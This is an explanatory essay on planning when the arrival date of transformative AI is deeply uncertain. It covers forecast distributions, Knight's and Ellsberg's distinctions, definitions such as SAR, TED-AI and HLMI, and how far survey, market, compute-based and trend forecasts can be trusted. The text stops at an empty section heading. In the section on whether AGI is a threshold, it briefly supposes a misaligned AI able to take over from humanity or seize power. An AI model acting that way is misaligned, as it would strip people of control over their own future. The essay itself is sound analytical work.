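# Planning when the arrival date of transformative AI is deeply uncertain

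## AI timelines and deep uncertainty: the basic ideas

An AI timeline is an estimate of when a specified level of artificial intelligence will arrive. It can come from a person's judgement or from a model that uses trends. Ideally it is a probability distribution, which spreads the chance of arrival over future years instead of naming a single one. Forecasters make timelines for many levels of AI, but planners mostly care about transformative AI, which is capable enough to cause civilisation-wide change, for example by doubling the pace of science and technology.

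People plan by timelines because most useful measures take a long time to work. A safety agency has to recruit and train its testers before it can test anything, and a doctoral student needs years to become useful. A measure's lead time is the time from the decision to adopt it until it works. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord explains why transformative AI is a natural deadline. People generally want their plans to pay off before it arrives, he argues, because it would probably disrupt any plan that matures later. An official who expects it in 2028 will skip a ten-year training programme that one who expects it in 2045 would start now.

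Neither official can look up who is right. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, found that experts' positions imply AGI arrival dates from months to decades away.

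### Reading a forecast as a distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo is an author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and a leading figure among those who expect powerful AI soon. In early 2026 Kokotajlo had a published forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces the curve, which has these main features:

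| Feature | What it means | Kokotajlo, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The single likeliest year, where the curve peaks | 2028 |
| Chance by the mode | Total probability up to and including the peak | 27% |
| Median | The year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2030 |
| 10th percentile | The year by which the chance reaches 10% | 2027 |
| 90th percentile | The year by which the chance reaches 90% | After 2050 |

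The peak of the curve is misleading. Although 2028 is the most likely single year for TED-AI to arrive, Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. The median is a better summary, though nothing special happens to the curve at that point. The width of the distribution is more useful to a planner. The 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, runs from 2027 to some year after 2050, and there is still a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it.

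The interval is also lopsided. The two-fifths of the probability between the 10th percentile and the median spans about three years, while the next two-fifths spans more than twenty. Statisticians call the stretched-out later side a long right tail, and it makes an average date nearly useless. If a forecaster moved the last tenth of the probability from 2060 to 2110, the mode, the median and the 80% interval would not change, but the average date would move five years later.

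Planners often benefit from dividing the curve into periods that matter to them. In the Forethought essay, Ord divides Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential term, which puts 28% of the probability in the current term (ending in January 2029), 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A plan built only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

On the same figures, a few years without TED-AI would make both arrival in the next term and very late arrival more likely. If TED-AI has not arrived by January 2029, and nothing else has changed the forecaster's mind, the first 28% drops out and the remaining 72% is scaled up to total 100%. The probability of arrival in the next term then rises from 35% to about 49%, and the probability for the most distant period rises from 24% to about 33%.

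A single number leaves out most of this. Ord warns that nearly everyone would hear "four years" as "between three and five", when Kokotajlo means a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance beyond 25. People can even argue while describing the same forecast, since "it could happen during this presidency" and "it probably won't" are both correct readings of Kokotajlo's.

### Risk, ordinary uncertainty and deep uncertainty

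On paper, a distribution for TED-AI looks much like one for rainfall or house fires, but the evidence behind it is different. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between three ways of arriving at a probability. With a perfect die, anyone can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a building catching fire that way, but can count the fires among many similar buildings. Knight called the remaining cases estimates, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances" because the situation is too nearly unique to count alongside others.

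Knight used "risk" for odds that people can measure, by calculation or by counting, and "uncertainty" for odds they can't. The distinction matters because people can pool risks. An insurer can't predict which house will burn, but the losses over thousands of houses add up to a steady cost. Planners can't pool the arrival of transformative AI in this way because it is a single event.

Later writers have split Knight's second category. One part is ordinary uncertainty, in which nobody knows the odds but people can estimate them and check how good their estimates are. An example is whether an AI system will exceed a given score on a given test by next December. Forecasters who answer many such questions are well calibrated if, for example, the events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecasting site Metaculus has a strong calibration record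 on questions that have resolved.

A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, suggests that people treat known odds and guessed odds differently even when money is at stake. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing black. But when the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", the same people take "black or yellow", because they know it covers exactly sixty balls. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow counts equally on both sides.

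Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately. They act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they do not expect the worst. A probability alone therefore does not show how much confidence a person has in it.

Deep uncertainty takes in more than missing odds. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of planning over many decades, defined it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

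- the right model of how the main driving forces relate to one another;
- the probabilities to put on the key quantities in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The field's handbook, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (edited by Marchau and colleagues, 2019), keeps the same three parts. In its wording, analysts "either struggle to or cannot specify" them (quoted in *How to think about an uncertain future*, weeatquince, 2020). The phrase about parties who cannot agree takes the idea well beyond Knight, because a committee can face deep uncertainty even when each member holds a confident probability.

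### Why AI timelines qualify

Transformative AI will arrive only once, if at all. No forecast of AGI has yet resolved, Sarma and colleagues point out, so nobody has a track record on the question, and good calibration on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to a long-term, vaguely defined one. There is also no evidence from past cases on how to weigh the forecasts of AI researchers, who know the technology, against those of superforecasters, who have exceptional records on short-term questions.

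The models are also in dispute, and an older case shows how hard such disputes are to settle. In the early 1970s a team working for the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, statesmen and scientists, used a computer model called World3 to argue that economic growth would outstrip the Earth's capacity within a century. Economists objected that the model left out prices, which lead people to use less of scarce resources or replace them. Other critics thought it far too pessimistic about technology. Lempert and colleagues use the case to argue that a model's structure determines which futures it can produce, and that no test can establish the right structure for the distant future because nobody can repeatedly compare the model's output with events.

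AI forecasters are in the same position. They disagree about whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough, how quickly AI would improve once it matched people, and how quickly it would spread through the economy. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Even if the parties agreed on the date, they would still disagree about how to plan, because they also value outcomes differently. Given the same forecast, a government official may give more weight to security risks and fear being caught unprepared, while a venture capitalist may give more weight to the benefits of innovation and fear that premature rules will stifle useful work.

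Forecasts of AI can also change the date of its arrival, since an optimistic forecast attracts money and talent and a pessimistic one may drive them away. Insurers do not face this complication, because their forecasts do not affect when houses burn.

Deep uncertainty is far from total ignorance. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment and trends in compute (the computing power used to train, run or experiment on AI systems) as robust signals, and specific arrival dates as weak ones.

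### Can a careful person always state a probability?

Many decision theorists would reject the idea of odds that nobody can state. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that people whose preferences among gambles meet seven consistency conditions behave as though they assign a definite probability to every event and choose the option with the best average result. On this view, a planner who declines to name a probability still acts on one. For example, spending nothing to prepare for transformative AI arriving in 2028 is a bet that it won't arrive then. The choices described in Ellsberg's urn example break one of Savage's conditions, but his defenders can reply that the people making those choices are mistaken.

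A milder objection is that the categories are too sharp. The essay *Risk and uncertainty* argues that the basis for a probability varies along a continuum, from extremely poor to extremely good, with no point at which estimates become impossible. Knight had already conceded much of this. He wrote that whether the odds are measurable does not affect how someone acts in an isolated case, because the person will put a rough fraction on their opinion and treat it like any other chance. Kokotajlo, for example, published a distribution.

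Lempert and colleagues accept that people can produce probabilities, and that formal decision analysis, which weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best average result, is the only logically consistent method when its assumptions hold. They object to how it works when a group uses it for long-range policy. They argue that expert probabilities for the far future are not much more accurate than the output of a structured group discussion, and that each party has a strong incentive to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants.

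Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of damage, but only if TED-AI arrives by the end of 2028. On average, the programme pays for itself if the chance of that is above one in three. A planner who adopts Kokotajlo's 27% expects $8.1 million of benefit and declines. A colleague who believes 40% expects $12 million and goes ahead. If they insist on one correct probability, they will argue about it, and the evidence may not settle the argument before they have to decide.

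If they accept that the probability is in dispute, they can revise the programme instead. A version that costs $11 million but also prevents $6 million of damage when TED-AI comes later pays for itself at any probability above about 21%, so both can support it.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Savage's followers are right that planners who refuse to give a probability still rely on one without stating it. But Savage's theorem allows people to hold different probabilities, and a public plan usually has to work under several people's probabilities. A planner does best to write down a distribution and then test the plan against other people's distributions too.

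### The opposing forces and the order of work

Much of the spread in predicted dates comes from two opposing forces, research feedback and bottlenecks. Research feedback is the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Strong feedback would concentrate probability in the next few years, and some of the researchers whose views Sarma and colleagues review think it could compress years of progress into months or weeks. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits overall progress however fast the other parts become. Persistent bottlenecks would make much later dates more likely. Candidates include compute, energy, money, political resistance and training data. One estimate is that language models will use up the stock of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Some researchers expect limits like these to leave a decade or more between AI that can fully automate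 research and AI that substantially exceeds people in nearly every field.

A planner who cannot wait for the argument to end can take the problem in this order:

1. **Fix the event.** Decide which level of AI the plan depends on, and whether that AI must merely exist in a laboratory, be in wide use, or have changed the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.
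2. **Judge the published forecasts.** Check which event each one concerns, how its maker produced it and what record that maker has.
3. **Estimate the forces.** Work out how strongly AI is speeding up AI research and what could hold it back. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a worker or task, is usually larger than the resulting speed-up of AI progress as a whole.
4. **Combine them into a range of dates**, with a tail on each side.
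5. **Choose a decision rule.** One option is to maximise the average result. Another is to look for a robust plan, which does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it is the best in none of them. A third is to limit regret, the gap between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have yielded.
6. **Divide the effort** between measures that pay off if AI comes early and measures that need a late arrival to bear fruit.
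7. **Set signals for revising the plan.** Warning time is how long passes between a recognised signal and the event it warns of. If a measure's lead time is longer than the warning time, the planner has to start it before any signal appears.

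## Choosing which event to forecast

People who ask when AGI will arrive may mean different events. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use that differ in both kind and difficulty. One of them, which appears in OpenAI's charter, is based on economically valuable work. One group of researchers adapts psychologists' tests to compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as memory and reasoning. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Other definitions require an AI to set and pursue complex goals on its own, or to carry out original science from hypothesis to experiment.

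An AI could meet one of these definitions but not the others, and the choice of definition affects plans. In wargames held in 2024, players' policy recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

A planner can ask what would have to happen for the plan to be needed, or to come too late, and then look for forecasts of that. This doesn't require deciding which definition is correct.

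### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often run together:

- **Capability existence:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment:** people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working.
- **Societal transformation:** AI has begun to change productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a significant scale.

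The gaps between these events can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The gaps may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster than wiring and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment.

The stages also differ in how easily outsiders can see them. Large job losses eventually appear in official statistics, but a new capability may not appear in any public source. A company can keep a system to itself for legal or strategic reasons, and laboratory tests measure narrow tasks better than broad, real-world ability. A planner whose decision depends on capability is therefore forecasting an event that may not be announced.

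Some important events do not require AGI. A system well short of general intelligence could help someone break into computer networks or design a pathogen. For this reason, several AI companies tie their safety rules to specific dangerous capabilities.

### How much the wording matters

The clearest evidence on wording comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in its final form in 2025, report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. They randomly assigned respondents to different questions, two of which concerned machines outperforming people at everything:

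| | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

For both questions, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

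The answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. The two medians are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. By comparison, the HLMI median moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

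Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about HLMI and full automation got different answers. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who answered about full automation had first considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also say that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite being instructed not to.

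It is safer to conclude that these researchers have no settled view about the complete automation of work than to discard 2116 as a mistake, and a planner shouldn't rely much on their median for either HLMI or full automation. One other result suggests that 2116 is too late, though. When respondents estimated how far their own field had come towards human-level performance, a simple projection of their answers reached that level in 19 years, close to the 24 years they gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. But the projection covers one field at a time, and the later answer may be the more considered one if thinking about actual jobs is what pushed the dates back.

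The form of the question affects the forecast even when the event stays the same. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years. The other half saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of this difference at ten to fifteen years. For HLMI in 2023 it was slightly larger, since people given probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away and people given periods put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally to get their combined forecast of 2047. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

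The 2023 figures are also old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon", and the 2023 answers appear to be the latest published.

### Superhuman AI researchers and top experts

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development often use narrower milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which exists roughly when an AI company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is TED-AI, the level in Kokotajlo's forecast, which must match top human experts across virtually all cognitive work, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills.

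SAR therefore concerns one kind of work in one industry. A system that is a poor trial lawyer or hospital manager could still qualify as SAR, but not as TED-AI, so Lifland and colleagues forecast the two separately. In November 2026 they all expected SAR in 2027, but put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Much of the recent evidence concerns SAR alone. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli objects that a report on how fast AI is accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic shows only that AI is automating AI research. People who expect TED-AI much later usually deny that such automation is evidence that TED-AI will follow soon. They argue that other things hold back progress from SAR to TED-AI, such as the need to collect data in fields outside AI research, and the report has no bearing on that argument.

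Evidence about when SAR will arrive can shift forecasts of TED-AI without bringing them closer together. Suppose two forecasters both expect SAR in 2031, but one expects TED-AI a year later, in 2032, and the other expects it fifteen years later, in 2046. New evidence then persuades both that SAR will come in 2028. If neither changes the expected gap, their TED-AI dates move three years earlier, to 2029 and 2043, but are still fourteen years apart.

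There is a reasonable case for a short gap. Sarma and colleagues report that critics of the bottleneck view think highly capable systems could find ways around apparent obstacles. Automated researchers could presumably also work on whatever AI still did badly. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck plausible but admits not having thought about it enough to join that debate. Planning requires a separate estimate of the gap, based on evidence specific to it.

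A changed economy is a further step beyond these milestones. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that some people expect the automation of AI research to transform the economy, while others are sceptical. It began a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to find out where they disagreed.

Skill at predicting the next year's AI progress does not show who is right about later milestones. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, checked a set of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

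### Is AGI a threshold at all?

Some AI researchers think it is a mistake to try to forecast when AGI will arrive. AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged", so a system may write expert code but fail at simple physical reasoning. These researchers argue that if this continues, no single quantity rises towards AGI and there is no agreed way to add up the different abilities, so the question of when AGI arrives has no answer.

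Sarma and colleagues reply that unevenness does not make every definition of AGI incoherent. If AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, it arrives when AI reaches that level on the last remaining task, however uneven the progress was. They concede that unevenness makes it hard to judge how far away AGI is. A system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far away, depending on what the other 20% contains.

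This reply preserves the definition but makes it less useful to a planner. If the event requires AI to have no weak spots left, it could come long after AI has radically changed most office work, or might never come because AI still fails at some task that hardly matters.

In the Forethought essay, Ord defends vaguer terms with a story about hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered the cloud. They were still right to plan for it by bringing ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view above. Ord compares AGI to the cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above it, and thinks both ideas are most useful from a distance. By early 2026, Ord already found the boundary of AGI a little blurry, since a piece in *Nature* had argued that existing systems should count as AGI.

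If the term is becoming less useful as the event gets closer, planners need a firmer definition. Ord defines the threshold by its consequences, as the point at which AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These consequences are easier to connect to a plan than a list of abilities is, but they could happen years apart. For example, an AI might be able to seize power while unemployment was still low. A planner who uses Ord's threshold should therefore still choose the consequence that would disrupt their plan.

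### Matching four decisions to their events

Four hypothetical people making plans at the end of 2026 all accept the same invented forecast. Its median dates are 2029 for SAR, 2033 for TED-AI, 2036 for heavy job losses in office work and 2040 for a doubling of the pace of science and technology.

A security chief at an AI company wants to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. The danger begins when a model worth stealing exists, even if it has not been released. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights too. The security chief should forecast when a SAR will arrive, or when a dangerous capability such as advanced hacking will arrive if that seems likely to come first.

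A funder is considering a grant for research on how to supervise AI systems that do AI research. The results must be ready before companies hand that research over, so this decision also depends on SAR. A grant to study the effects of AI on wages would depend on a much later event.

A labour ministry designing a retraining scheme for office workers should forecast when jobs will be lost in the occupations the scheme covers, an event in the transformation stage. Full automation of labour would be the wrong event to forecast, because by then there would be no occupations left to retrain for.

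A final example is a graduate considering a ten-year path to a senior post in science policy. Ord's reasoning applies because the career should have its effect before AI transforms the setting the graduate would work in. The doubling of scientific progress is a reasonable marker of that transformation.

Subtracting each plan's lead time from the date of its event gives the latest start that still has an even chance of being ready. The last column repeats the sum with the TED-AI date, as if all four people had simply looked up "AGI":

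| Decision | Event to track | Median date | Lead time | Latest start | Latest start using 2033 for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | SAR | 2029 | 3 years | 2026 | 2030 |
| Safety research grant | SAR | 2029 | 2 years | 2027 | 2031 |
| Retraining scheme | Heavy job losses in office work | 2036 | 4 years | 2032 | 2029 |
| Ten-year career plan | Doubled pace of science | 2040 | 10 years | 2030 | 2023 |

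If they all used the same date, the security chief and the funder would start after the event they were preparing for, and the ministry would start three years earlier than necessary. The graduate would conclude that the moment had passed in 2023 and give up a plan that still had a better-than-even chance. Planning around the median would give the security chief only an even chance of being ready in time, which is a low standard for protecting model weights, so the chief would want to use an earlier point on the curve.

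### Comparing dates for different events

The most common mistake with timelines is to compare dates for different events, which is easy to do when the events share a label. Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI covers every task and includes a condition on cost. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses the same initials for "human-level" machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means being better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecast is 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the 2047 forecast from Grace and colleagues, but the later survey dropped physical work and the condition on cost, and it drew on a different group of people, so the gap doesn't show that experts cut their estimate by 17 years.

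The opposite error is also possible. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for AGI among experts who answered in April and May 2026. This date is not directly comparable with the 2047 of Grace and colleagues, although the two are only three years apart, because the institute asked about a different event. It asked when most of its panel would agree that a commercial system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

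The 2050 median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of that 80%. They put three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, or about 60% overall, so their unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065.

Specialists make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues warn against confusing the stages, but they write that full automation of labour in the survey requires economic deployment, when respondents were told to ignore adoption. Tadepalli sums up the forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 as a prediction of "superintelligence in 2027". TED-AI only has to match top experts, though, and many writers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass them.

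A planner should record the terms of each forecast beside its date: which tasks, compared with which people, at what cost, at which stage and on what conditions. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so an official considering such a slowdown can't use their dates unchanged. If two forecasts have different terms, the planner should estimate the time between the two events before comparing the dates, and should not average the dates.

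## Judging how far published forecasts can be trusted

Two forecasts of the same event can deserve different amounts of trust because they rely on different methods. Nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative AI, so a planner has to judge each one by its method and by how that method has done on questions whose answers are known.

### How each method produces a date

Most published dates come from five kinds of source. The results in this table concern different events, so they aren't directly comparable.

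| Source | How it produces a date | A recent result | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Researchers give dates or probabilities, and the organisers combine them | 2047 for HLMI (2023) | Answers depend heavily on wording |
| Prediction platforms | Many users forecast a question with exact terms, and the site combines their answers | About 2033 for AGI (early 2026) | Terms that a site can check are often easier to meet than AGI, so dates run early |
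| Compute-based models | The modeller estimates how much compute AGI needs and when developers will have it | About 2033 for transformative AI (March 2026) | Small changes to uncertain inputs can move the date by decades |
| Trend extrapolation | The forecaster extends a measured trend to a level that seems sufficient | SAR by the end of 2027 (November 2026) | The trend can break, or the measure can miss the ability that matters |
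| Company leaders | They draw on unpublished results and their own plans | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic, March 2025) | Dates run somewhat early, and the speaker has something to sell |

The large surveys of AI researchers don't fit well with the idea that forecasters always place advanced AI about the same distance away. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If respondents had simply been postponing the date as time passed, the distance would have stayed the same. According to Sarma and colleagues, studies of old predictions did find that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were writing, though the data were limited.

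Forecasting platforms reflect news faster than surveys do. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Markets where people bet money are less reliable on distant questions, because a bet that resolves in twenty years ties up the stake until then. Few people trade, so a wealthy participant with an interest in AI companies could move the price.

The best-known compute-based model is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020. Cotra used the computation performed by a human brain, over a human lifetime or over the course of evolution, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then projected when developers could afford that much. The median forecast was about 2050. Cotra moved it to about 2040 two years later, after algorithms had improved and spending had grown faster than expected.

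Estimates of the brain's computation differ by several factors of ten, and the effect on a forecast depends on how fast compute is growing. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the forecast date by only about a year and a half. If spending reached a limit and compute grew by 40% a year instead (an invented figure), the same error would move the date by almost seven years.

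Forecasters who extrapolate from measurements must still choose the threshold that the trend has to reach. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI can complete at a given success rate. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon needed for fully automated coding from three years of work to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

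The choice of tasks matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon is around 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's set. Its author had expected a factor of about four. At the same doubling rate, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress, so two people extending the time-horizon trend could disagree by that much just because they measured different tasks.

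Company leaders can see unreleased systems, but they also raise money on their forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned Anthropic's forecast into a checkable claim and gave it a probability of around 6%. Companies' investments don't independently confirm their forecasts because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the biggest investors are often the companies with the boldest timelines. Investment is sometimes treated as a more honest forecast than speech, since companies lose money if they are wrong, but a company may also spend because it fears a rival will reach transformative AI first, even if it doubts that anyone will do so soon.

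### What RAND's ratings mean

Sarma and colleagues grade six signals by robustness:

| Rating | Signals |
|---|---|
| High | Compute trends; capital investment; the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates |
| Medium | Whether performance keeps improving predictably as developers add compute and data |
| Low | Specific arrival dates; forecasts of economic impact |

A high rating means that a signal is consistent and comes from independent sources, not that it predicts arrival dates accurately. Compute trends, for example, are a good guide to the resources available for training, but more compute might not be enough for AGI.

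The rating for the shift towards earlier dates looks too high. Surveys, forecasting platforms and models all moved in the same direction, but the people behind them read one another's work and watch the same benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce shared errors. Agreement between the three methods should therefore count for less than three independent confirmations.

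### The track record

Early forecasts of AI did badly. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of AI timelines and concluded, as quoted by Sarma and colleagues, that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This history is a reason to distrust confident dates from experts, but most of the predictions were informal remarks about vague targets, so it can't show which modern method is best.

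More recent forecasters have answered precise questions, and many of those have now resolved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, and only slightly. These are some of the results:

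| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
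| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

The mathematics forecast, from AI Impacts' partly published 2024 survey, was almost three decades too late. Experts on a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute panel were divided. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. In 2026, AI solved the one on the equations of fluid flow.

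Todd was more bullish than most and still underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. Even *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) underestimated revenue. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

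Todd gives two reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has risen from 2% to 4% should next double to 8%, so a forecaster who adds another two points will guess far too low.

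Todd suggests a rule of thumb that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to eighteen. Multiplying the lead time of Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of late 2026 by the same one to three gives a range from late 2026 to mid-2030. But the rule describes short-range forecasts and may not hold for longer ones.

A planner should be careful about turning these misses into a general correction such as "subtract three years". Most of them happened because the faster trend unexpectedly persisted, so they are not independent. Eighteen months in which progress beat expectations might be weak evidence about the next eighteen, particularly now that forecasters have seen the faster trend and adjusted to it.

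The direction of error also depends on what people are forecasting. They can underestimate progress in the technology while overestimating how quickly society will respond to it. Open Philanthropy's analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and in research publications. The forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI checked show a similar split. The 421 participants, mostly junior people who expected human-level AI soon, did well on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. But they thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

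### How far near-term success carries over

A forecaster who correctly predicted last year's benchmark scores has shown an understanding of how those scores rise. That understanding helps in forecasting transformative AI only to the extent that the scores track the abilities that matter, and the two main camps disagree about how closely they do. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Erdil can expect the same benchmark scores as Lifland and still expect transformative AI to arrive late, because he thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to human-level AI than Lifland does.

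A single test result can leave a planner almost as unsure as before about which forecasts to trust. In an invented example, a planner thinks that an early-arrival view and a late-arrival view are equally likely to be right. Those with the early view gave an 80% chance that AI would pass a certain coding test this year, and those with the late view gave 60%. The AI passes. The planner should now put the probability that the early view is right at 80/(80 + 60), or about 57%, up from 50%. A result can shift that probability a lot only if one camp expected it and the other thought it very unlikely.

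Discussion has not closed the gap either. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and debated them in stages, but the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI at the end.

Near-term success carries over to some extent. Todd expected a large gap between solving hard mathematics problems with known answers and producing new mathematics, and so gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. The gap turned out to be small. But answers in mathematics are easy to check, as they are in the programming tasks on which time horizons are longest. Much work in management, diplomacy or medicine gives slower and less certain feedback. A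 good record on benchmarks is therefore some evidence about the date of SAR, weaker evidence about TED-AI, and weaker still about the date of a transformed economy.

### One team's revisions

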